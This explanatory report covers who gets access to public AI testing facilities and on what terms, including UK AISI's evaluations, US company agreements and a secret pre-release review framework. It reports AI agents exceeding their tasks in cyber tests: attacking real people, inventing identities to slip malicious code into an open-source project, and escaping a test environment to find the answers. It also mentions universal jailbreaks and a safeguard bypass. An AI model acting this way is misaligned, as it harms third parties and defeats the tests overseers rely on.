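# Access to shared public AI testing infrastructure: who gets it and on what terms

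## What an AI test needs and which terms govern access

Governments now run or pay for facilities that test artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some are national institutes whose staff examine new models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Others are public computing programmes, which lend researchers processing power, or testbeds where companies can bring their own systems. All have limited capacity, so they need rules on who may use them, whose tests run first, who pays and what participants may publish.

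### A hacking test and its ingredients

In November 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government's science department, tested how well GPT-6.2 Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model, could hack a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network for practice attacks. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, this one, named Zero Energy, had no weak path built in for a model to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model broke in on all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 in model usage. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed at every attempt. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) states that the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the scores do not show what a member of the public could get them to do.

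A test like this is an evaluation, a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. It was also pre-deployment testing, because AISI ran it from 10 to 13 November, before OpenAI launched the model. At that stage the developer, the company that built the model, can still change it or hold it back.

Every evaluation depends on testing infrastructure. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar term for the computing power, access to models, test data, scoring tools, and the funding and agreements that keep all of these available. Evaluations also need secure premises and staff. Most of the difficulty arises because different parties control different parts of this infrastructure.

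The model belongs to its developer. AISI has no legal power to make a company share its model, so it relies on goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

Computing power affects test results because a model that works for longer often gets further. Models read and write text in short chunks called tokens, and a tester usually caps the number a model may use in one attempt. In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on an easier range, a 32-step attack that would take a person about 20 hours by AISI's estimate. With a cap of 100 million tokens per attempt, the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* notes that performance was still rising at the cap, so a tester limited to a fraction of those tokens would have reported weaker hacking ability.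 Who controls the computing power depends on how testers get access to the model. If they use it over the internet, it usually runs on the developer's servers, and the developer can limit how many requests they send. If the developer has published the model for download, testers need their own machines.

The test tasks were AISI's. The Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Such tasks don't stay useful for long. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, when the results came out. Once every strong model solves a range, testers can no longer use it to tell which models are stronger, and the operator (the body that runs a shared test facility and applies its access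 rules) has to pay for another.

The need for secure premises became pressing in August 2026, when AISI disclosed an incident in one of its own cyber evaluations. It had given AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, access to the internet. In a small number of runs, the agents used it to take sustained action against real people, well outside their task. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, so for some weeks a national institute with models, tasks and money lacked a place safe enough for its most dangerous work. By 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and resumed most of its testing.

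AISI hires its staff from the same small pool as the companies whose models it tests, and it pays less. Cavanaugh and Camilleri judge that it has still recruited well.

### How far inside the model a tester can look

"Access to a model" can mean anything from using it through a chat window to having a full copy of it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels.

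With black-box access, a tester sends the model questions or tasks and reads its output. Sometimes the output includes the chain of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it answers. Those notes help a tester tell a real failure from a refusal or an attempt that fell short of the model's ability.

Grey-box access adds partial information from inside the model. A common example is log-probabilities, which show how likely each possible next word was. They give steadier measurements than the answer alone because they also show how close the alternatives were.

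White-box access also lets a tester examine the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that make up the model) and activations (the values that pass through the network as it runs), and fine-tune the model (train it further). The tester can then check whether a little extra training brings out a dangerous ability that ordinary questions did not reveal.

Developers have reasons to limit access, since log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and weights are valuable enough to steal. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks. An interface can let testers use some white-box tools without holding the weights, and other industries already rely on non-disclosure agreements, expiring accounts and supervised reading rooms. They concede that some newer privacy technology is still too slow and cumbersome for large models.

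Deep access is of limited use if testers have little time. Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers tend to get days rather than weeks. AISI and Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AISI's dates for GPT-6.2 Astra span four days. That is enough time to run an existing range, but hardly enough to also notice something odd and then design and run a new test for it.

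### Why testers ask for models with fewer safeguards

Public models usually have at least two kinds of safeguards. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and they add classifiers, which are separate programs that scan conversations and block some of them. A version with reduced safeguards lacks some or all of these protections. Specialists call a model without the trained refusals "helpful-only".

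Testers want such a version because a refusal hides the ability they are trying to measure. If the public model declines to attack a network, the tester learns only that a safeguard worked on that occasion, not whether the attack would have succeeded. That ability matters because safeguards fail. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks (inputs that get past a model's protections) against even the best-defended systems.

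AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers also frequently give CAISI models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, and CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Some of that work can take place in classified environments, which few outside researchers could enter.

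Testing a model without its safeguards shows what it can do. To find out how much of that ability reaches ordinary users, a tester also needs the version with safeguards. Lending out the version without them is risky because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, a malicious evaluator could use it to help with a real cyberattack.

### Access in two directions

A public tester needs access to companies' models. Companies and outside researchers, including independent evaluators (testers that belong to neither the developer nor a government), want access to what the public has paid for, such as computing time, test data and perhaps a range like Zero Energy. In July 2026, for example, NIST unveiled a platform that grades models in selected areas on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

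An institute without legal powers has to ask a developer for its model and accept the developer's conditions, while a developer that wants a score from a public platform has to accept the operator's. Some public tools are open to everyone. AISI released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, as open source in April 2024, and anyone can download it. The download does not include an unreleased model to test or the processors to run one.

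### Four terms of access

Eligibility is the most basic term. A related term is access priority, which determines whose test runs first when capacity or time is short. In its first year, AISI concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones in general ability. Such a rule could leave older or more specialised systems untested.

Access terms also determine who pays for a test. An operator can let users in free, charge them only the extra cost of their own test, or use full-cost pricing, which adds a contribution to the facility's fixed costs. The last two can differ widely. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at the median price cost about $2,000 in model usage, far less than five months of specialist work on the range. High prices could steer users towards short, cheap tests or keep poorer users away.

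Confidentiality terms govern what a tester may disclose, to whom, when and after whose review. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually grant access to non-public information through bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. Timing can matter to readers. AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra before the launch but published its results about two weeks after it. Testers may also put less effort into studying a risk if they cannot publish what they find.

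Someone must also choose which risks to test. Adan and colleagues distinguish design authority, the power to decide what to test, how to test it and how to score it, from infrastructure authority, control of the computing, data, money and model access the test depends on. An organisation often has one without the other. A university group might design an excellent test but be unable to run it, while a company with plenty of computing power might run only tests that others wrote. AISI spent thousands of hours building its own test suites, which focus on cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards and effects on society. A risk could go untested if nobody with the infrastructure chooses to examine it, even when others want to.

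### National institutes since 2023

Britain set up its institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, defined its focus as the most advanced AI capabilities. Its work would cover safety and security, and include both open-source systems and those that developers keep behind access controls. The United States announced its own institute the same month, after President Biden's executive order on AI, and housed it in NIST.

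In February 2024 AISI reported that it had started testing models before their release, and in April the UK and US governments agreed to test models jointly. The American institute signed its first company agreements in August, with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, these set up a framework for the institute to access major new models before and after release. By the end of the year the two institutes had published joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

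Other governments followed, and in 2024 the new bodies formed an international network. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The word "safety" then began to disappear from the names. The British body became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, keeping the initials AISI. The American one became CAISI in June 2025. The network, once the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

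The American body has since changed its name again. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", though some had yet to do so, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. By October, AISI was calling its American partner the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) uses the short form CAISSI, with a second S. The company agreements of May 2026 predate the change and use the older name, CAISI.

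## The United States: company agreements and the 30-day government preview

The US government gets early access to new AI models in two ways. CAISI has signed agreements with individual companies since 2024. In June 2026 President Trump added a preview scheme for models that are unusually good at hacking. Under it, the government can examine such a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other outside organisations. Both arrangements are formally voluntary. The administration finished writing the preview scheme's rules in August 2026 and has refused to publish them.

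### From two agreements to five

The August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, both memoranda of understanding, covered access to models and joint research on how to measure and reduce risks. NIST also planned to work with the British institute to suggest safety improvements to the two companies.

The Trump administration later renegotiated both agreements. According to NIST, the new versions reflect directives from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 strategy. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. This brought the total to five companies, and Meta was not one of them.

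The stated purpose of the agreements narrowed. In 2024 NIST described it as safety research across a range of risk areas, but by 2026 it cited national security and helping the government understand how American AI compares with that of other countries. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar shift in White House policy, from AI safety towards AI security. Without seeing the contracts, outsiders can't tell how much the new wording changed the tests.

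Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, was CAISI's director for four days that spring before officials reportedly pushed him out, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Chris Fall replaced him.

### What NIST discloses about the tests

NIST has disclosed that its more than 40 evaluations included some of models that remained unreleased, and that staff from other agencies can take part in evaluations. These staff also give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across government that CAISI convenes on national security concerns about AI.

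Neither of NIST's announcements includes the text of an agreement or states how long CAISI gets with a model, whether it can examine the model's internals or only send it questions, or whether a company can review findings before CAISI publishes them. The announcements also don't list the evaluations, so the figure of 40 could mean 40 models or a few models tested many times. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing.

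Since its joint evaluations with AISI, CAISI has published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. DeepSeek offers its models for download, so CAISI could test them without negotiating terms with the company.

### From 90 days to 30

The preview scheme grew out of alarm over Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that AISI tested in April 2026. Anthropic had given it to selected partners and declined to release it to the public. By May the White House had drafted an order that would have let the government study such models for up to 90 days.

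The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign it. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air, Lawfare reported. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and worried about competition with China, according to CyberScoop.

Accounts differ on who changed Trump's mind. The Washington Post reported that his adviser David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg called him at the last minute, but Musk and Meta denied it, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*. The article also cites reports that technology companies had pushed for a window of only 14 days. The White House settled on 30, and Trump approved the order once he felt that enough of the industry would go along, according to a news account in the University of Georgia's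 *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. LaCasse, who covers the subject for the privacy association IAPP, found the signed version almost identical to the draft apart from the length of the window.

The cut from 90 days to 30 may be smaller than it looks, because the two periods seem to end at different points. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, which drew on a leaked copy, described the 90 days as ending at a model's wider release. In the signed order, the 30 days end when the developer plans to give the model to other "trusted partners", who get it before the public does. The order sets no length for that partner stage, so if it lasts two months, the government will have had the model for three months by the time the public can buy access.

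Even 30 days is far longer than most outside testers get, though too short to build a new cyber range like Zero Energy.

### Section 3 of the order, step by step

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the following process.

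1. The agencies build a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities, and choose the score above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners. This access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure.
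4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, with the aim of strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure such as banks and utilities.

The section closes with a limit. Nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

Under this arrangement, the government gets access first, then the partners, then everyone else. Models qualify based only on their hacking ability, so one that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at cyberattacks would be excluded. CAISI could still examine that model if its developer had a company agreement.

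The benchmark also measures what a model can do, which differs from what it tends to do when left alone. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed environment during a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where they found the test's answers. Anthropic then reported three incidents of its own. PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models* quotes Rohan Kodialam, head of Sphinx AI, who argues that capability and control are separate problems and that passing a government test does not prove a model safe. A cyber benchmark might have shown that OpenAI's models were skilled hackers, but not that they would hack a real company to finish an exercise.

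NIST has only a consulting role, and the order doesn't name CAISI, though CAISI has the longest record of testing companies' models. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear which organisations will do technical work such as building the benchmark, and with what resources. It also says dangerous models could be missed if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short.

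In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* argued that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It proposed bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres already hold defence contracts, have secure premises and do not depend on AI developers for money. An extra assessor would take time, which is difficult to fit into a 30-day window, but the centres could review the benchmark before any model arrived.

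### A seven-page framework

The agencies had until 1 August to turn section 3 into a working framework. On 3 August the White House said it had met the deadline, but it did not say what the framework contained. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The one request of theirs that has become public was to keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a product by giving them to different users, without government interference during development. The White House agreed, according to Politico reporting cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

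On 4 August the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, briefed more than ten companies on the framework, including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Officials shared the details only with the companies in the room, according to 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, and the White House had not put any one official in charge.

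Two people familiar with the meeting told Reuters that the tests would leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The order itself makes no such exception. A check before release is worth more for an open model than for a closed one, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that some open models now come close to the best closed ones on cyber benchmarks. But the scheme is voluntary, and foreign developers of open models might have stayed away anyway.

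The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act. On 1 September it sued four parts of the government in federal court in Washington over what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime", as Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reported. The government soon handed over 132 pages. According to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), nearly all the substance was greyed out, and the pages revealed almost nothing except the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions.

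In mid-September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, its legal basis, the identity of the trusted partners and the terms for joining a related clearinghouse. On 30 October, the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the government did so despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

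The government had to supply an index of the records it withheld, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes it. The framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. In another 28 records, nearly all of them emails, the government tells AI companies which trusted partners it has cleared to use a covered model before release. The earliest of these is dated 25 June, so officials were approving partners about five weeks before they had finished the rules.

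In the index, the government also wrote that it had derived the partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. If partners are chosen mainly from developers' customer lists, a hospital or bank that already buys from a developer could get early access, but a university lab or independent evaluator that does not would struggle to get it.

In early November the framework remained secret, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal in the case documents.

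### Arguments over the secrecy

The government opposes disclosure mainly on national security grounds. In its October letter, it claims that disclosure could cause "grave damage" and cites a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information. It also treats the partners' names as confidential business information and claims the usual protections for legal advice and internal deliberation.

These grounds are stronger for some of the material than for the rest. A list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking model would interest a foreign intelligence service, and if the benchmark's threshold were public, a developer could train a model to score just below it. The case for secrecy is less clear for the procedure, which covers how a company applies, what the government may do with a model and how long each step takes. The order has already made much of this public. In August a White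 House official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone". The official implied that the framework was not classified, which is hard to reconcile with the national security claim in October.

Most critics ask for only partial disclosure. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other groups wrote to Trump on 9 September to request the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operating details, but accepted that the government might have good reason to withhold some parts. The signatories ranged from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. The groups argued that rules known only to the largest companies put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and that Congress needs to see the framework while it considers its own legislation.

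The point about competition is hard to dismiss, because a small developer that does not know the rules cannot plan a release around them, while three of its largest rivals helped edit the draft.

Protect Democracy worries more about abuse of power. Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch is in effect choosing which companies can release products and which customers get them, and that nobody outside can check whether it favours its friends. This claim goes further than the order's text, which gives the government no power to block a release. Whether it holds in practice depends on how free a company is to refuse.

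### The June 2026 export controls

A dispute that began ten days after the order is the best evidence on that question. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. On 12 June Lutnick ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

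The legal basis for the intervention was export control, the government's power to restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls the intervention the first by a government to suspend general access to a model.

The government acted on a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The bypass led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic argues in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that this was a minor breach, because many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and every model it tried could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic is an interested party, but the government has released little of its own case for comparison. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said at the time that it had received no detailed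 written support for the government's position.

On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic, which gave no figures from those tests.

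Anthropic also announced four commitments alongside the return of its models:

- It will give the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic engineers on hand during testing.
- It will notify officials quickly of serious jailbreaks and share the fixes for independent testing.
- It will set up teams to work on government priorities and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.
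- It will work towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry, and contribute tests and tools that the government can use.

Anthropic had already been doing some of this with the government for nearly two years. The offer of computing power is notable because the order does not specify who pays for tests. The offer saves public money, but it makes the government depend on the company it is testing for part of its testing infrastructure. A large evaluation could then need more computing power than the company is willing to supply.

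The offer of tests raises a similar problem over who designs them. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. If the government adopts it, officials will judge the companies' products by a measure the companies wrote. The scale would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. An agreed scale might have prevented or shortened the June dispute.

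### How voluntary the access is

The bar on mandatory licensing covers only section 3 of the order. A separate clause preserves every power that departments already hold by law, including export control. The administration can therefore truthfully call the preview voluntary while keeping the means to take a model off the market. RUSI's essay makes the same point: "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded".

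The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026, after the company refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Bove adds that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which open hostility with the government could have complicated.

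In late June the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). OpenAI complied, then released the models more widely in July. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that the administration was running a "soft compliance" system, in which a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House considers its model a security risk.

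That probably overstates what the June episode shows. The government used its export powers over a reported flaw in a model already on sale, and there is no public example of it punishing a company for declining a preview. Companies have also had considerable influence over the terms. They got a shorter preview window, though not the 14 days some had reportedly sought, and they can still run A/B tests. The evidence fits a bargain in which large developers can negotiate how they cooperate but would take a serious risk by refusing to.

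Customers may add to the pressure to take part. Kumesh Aroomoogan, founder of the compliance company ZeroDrift, told PYMNTS that once one bank asks whether a model has been through federal testing, the question will appear on every supplier's security questionnaire. A small developer outside the scheme could then lose business because its model hasn't been tested, even though the developer has never seen the test's rules.

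The administration has so far kept to voluntary methods. In September 2026 it secured further company commitments, this time on internal controls and independent audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes them as a continuation of self-regulation. By contrast, when Anthropic's models returned in June, the company called for strong regulation that applies equally to every frontier developer, with a "durable, transparent process" for government involvement in releases.

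## The United Kingdom: voluntary access and the 2026 dispute over who tests first

AISI has tested unreleased models from the leading American developers since its early months, although no law requires them to provide access. But in September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first, and reporters then learned that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to let US agencies examine new models before the British did. The White House reportedly withdrew the request in October. The dispute showed that AISI's access depends on the US government as well as on the companies' goodwill.

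### What the memoranda promise

The British government has published memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three are voluntary and not legally binding, and they give more space to public services, science and economic growth than to testing. Only Google DeepMind's includes a promise of access to models.

Anthropic was the first to sign a memorandum with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent department, in February 2025. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the company and DSIT continue their joint research into the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. OpenAI's terms from that July are looser, because under the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), cooperation on risks "may include" a new programme for sharing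 technical information with AISI.

Google DeepMind went further in December 2025. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), it is to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models", meaning its most advanced ones, for 36 months. The memorandum does not specify whether "priority" means access before release, access before other outside testers, or just quick service. It also sets no minimum testing time and does not mention versions with reduced safeguards.

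On the same day, Google DeepMind and AISI announced a second memorandum, on research. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) lists shared access to the company's models, data and ideas, and joint publications, as parts of the partnership. The first research topics include ways to monitor a model's chain of thought and the effects of AI on the labour market, according to AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*.

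Microsoft announced agreements with AISI and CAISI in May 2026. Its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* refers in general terms to testing the company's frontier models with both institutes. It describes the British part as research into methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities and safeguards, plus a study of how chatbots deal with people in sensitive situations. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* gives a similar description. Outsiders have only these announcements, not the agreement itself, so they can't tell whether Microsoft has promised AISI access to any model before release.

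The three published memoranda contain no terms on the confidentiality of test results, or on whether a company can review AISI's findings before publication or delay their release. Google DeepMind's memorandum has a clause on data, but it deals with privacy law. Each memorandum allows for separate binding agreements, so the terms that matter most to a tester are probably in private contracts of the kind Brundage and colleagues describe.

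### What companies hand over in practice

Companies have given AISI more than the memoranda require. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes in-depth access from Anthropic and OpenAI, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards. In July 2026, AISI ran cyber tests on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the developers' cyber classifiers off, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

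Access can also continue after the first test. AISI examined Claude Mythos Preview before its deployment, then received a newer checkpoint (a saved version of the same model). The newer version was better at hacking and was the first to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges. If Anthropic had supplied only the first version, AISI's published scores would have understated the model's later capabilities.

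AISI's record on publication is mixed. According to an older count in Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, AISI had evaluated 22 models without naming them and published only two detailed evaluations. Across the 22, it had logged 1.8 million attempts to break safeguards and get the models to perform illicit tasks, and every model proved vulnerable to jailbreaks. A bank choosing between two of those models could not have determined from these results which was more vulnerable.

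More recently, AISI has published unflattering results about named models. On 28 September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (which reach victims through software they rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Six weeks later OpenAI gave AISI its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to test before launch, so in this case at least, AISI did not lose access because of bad publicity. Companies may still influence the wording or timing of such reports.

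### Money and the choice of tests

Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that Bloomberg calls AISI the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, but the ranking comes without a budget figure. AISI's visible problems in 2026 were a lack of secure premises and the loss of access to a model, and more money would have helped only with the premises.

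AISI says it studied more than 30 frontier systems in roughly its first two years. According to techUK (2025), the technology industry's trade body, it generally looks for questions on which companies, governments, academics and the public know too little. That criterion is broad enough to justify almost any test. AISI's recent work suggests that incidents also influence its choices.

AISI ran 122 cyber tests over four days in July and recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of them, eWeek reports. Agents running Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented online identities and tried to persuade a maintainer to approve the code. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm.

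AISI staff then rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation to study why this had happened. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently used invalid justifications to conclude that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly. The September evaluation of GPT-6 Astra examined the same kind of attack.

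The American preview scheme measures only models' hacking ability, not whether they launch attacks without being asked. If AISI lost early access to American models, there would be fewer chances to find such behaviour before release.

### September 2026

On 1 September, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5.1 on general sale and released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The Financial Times then reported that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* notes that this was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model.

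AISI could still use Fable 5.1 as an ordinary customer. Anthropic describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards added to Fable. Those safeguards restrict the abilities that AISI wants to measure.

Anthropic did not publicly explain the omission. In its release post, the company said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible" (quoted in Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). This suggests, but does not confirm, that the US government was involved in the restriction.

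OpenAI, by contrast, let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before releasing it that week, on 3 September. OpenAI rated the model "critical" for cybersecurity. When journalists asked about Anthropic, the Cabinet Office cited the OpenAI test and said AISI was still working closely with both companies. British officials privately worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to the Financial Times.

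Politico gave a fuller explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which also runs much of the American preview scheme. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The next day, a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

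All of these sources were unnamed, but they came from both governments, which makes the basic account fairly solid. Almost nothing was said on the record. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that neither company would comment and that the White House did not respond to Politico or Bloomberg. Henry de Zoete of AISI acknowledged only that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

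The link between the request and Mythos 5.1 is weaker. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing models and that this prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. Politico reported more cautiously that the White House had asked them to stop and that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far. Butcher also dates the order to September, which would put it at most a day before the model's release, unless September is only when the news came out.

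### The American reasons

The senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said that US agencies went first "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

A model that finds software flaws well gives an advantage to whoever has it first, so a government has good reason to let its own defenders patch their systems before the model is shared abroad. Executive Order 14409 follows the same sequence. In July CNBC had reported, also from unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for their lists of early partners, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House called participation voluntary.

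The argument supports making AISI wait, but not past the release date. An institute that receives a model after launch can still publish useful results, but those results can no longer persuade the developer to fix the model before release or hold it back. If the American review lasts until release, asking AISI to wait therefore has the same effect as refusing it pre-release access, which may be what happened with Mythos 5.1.

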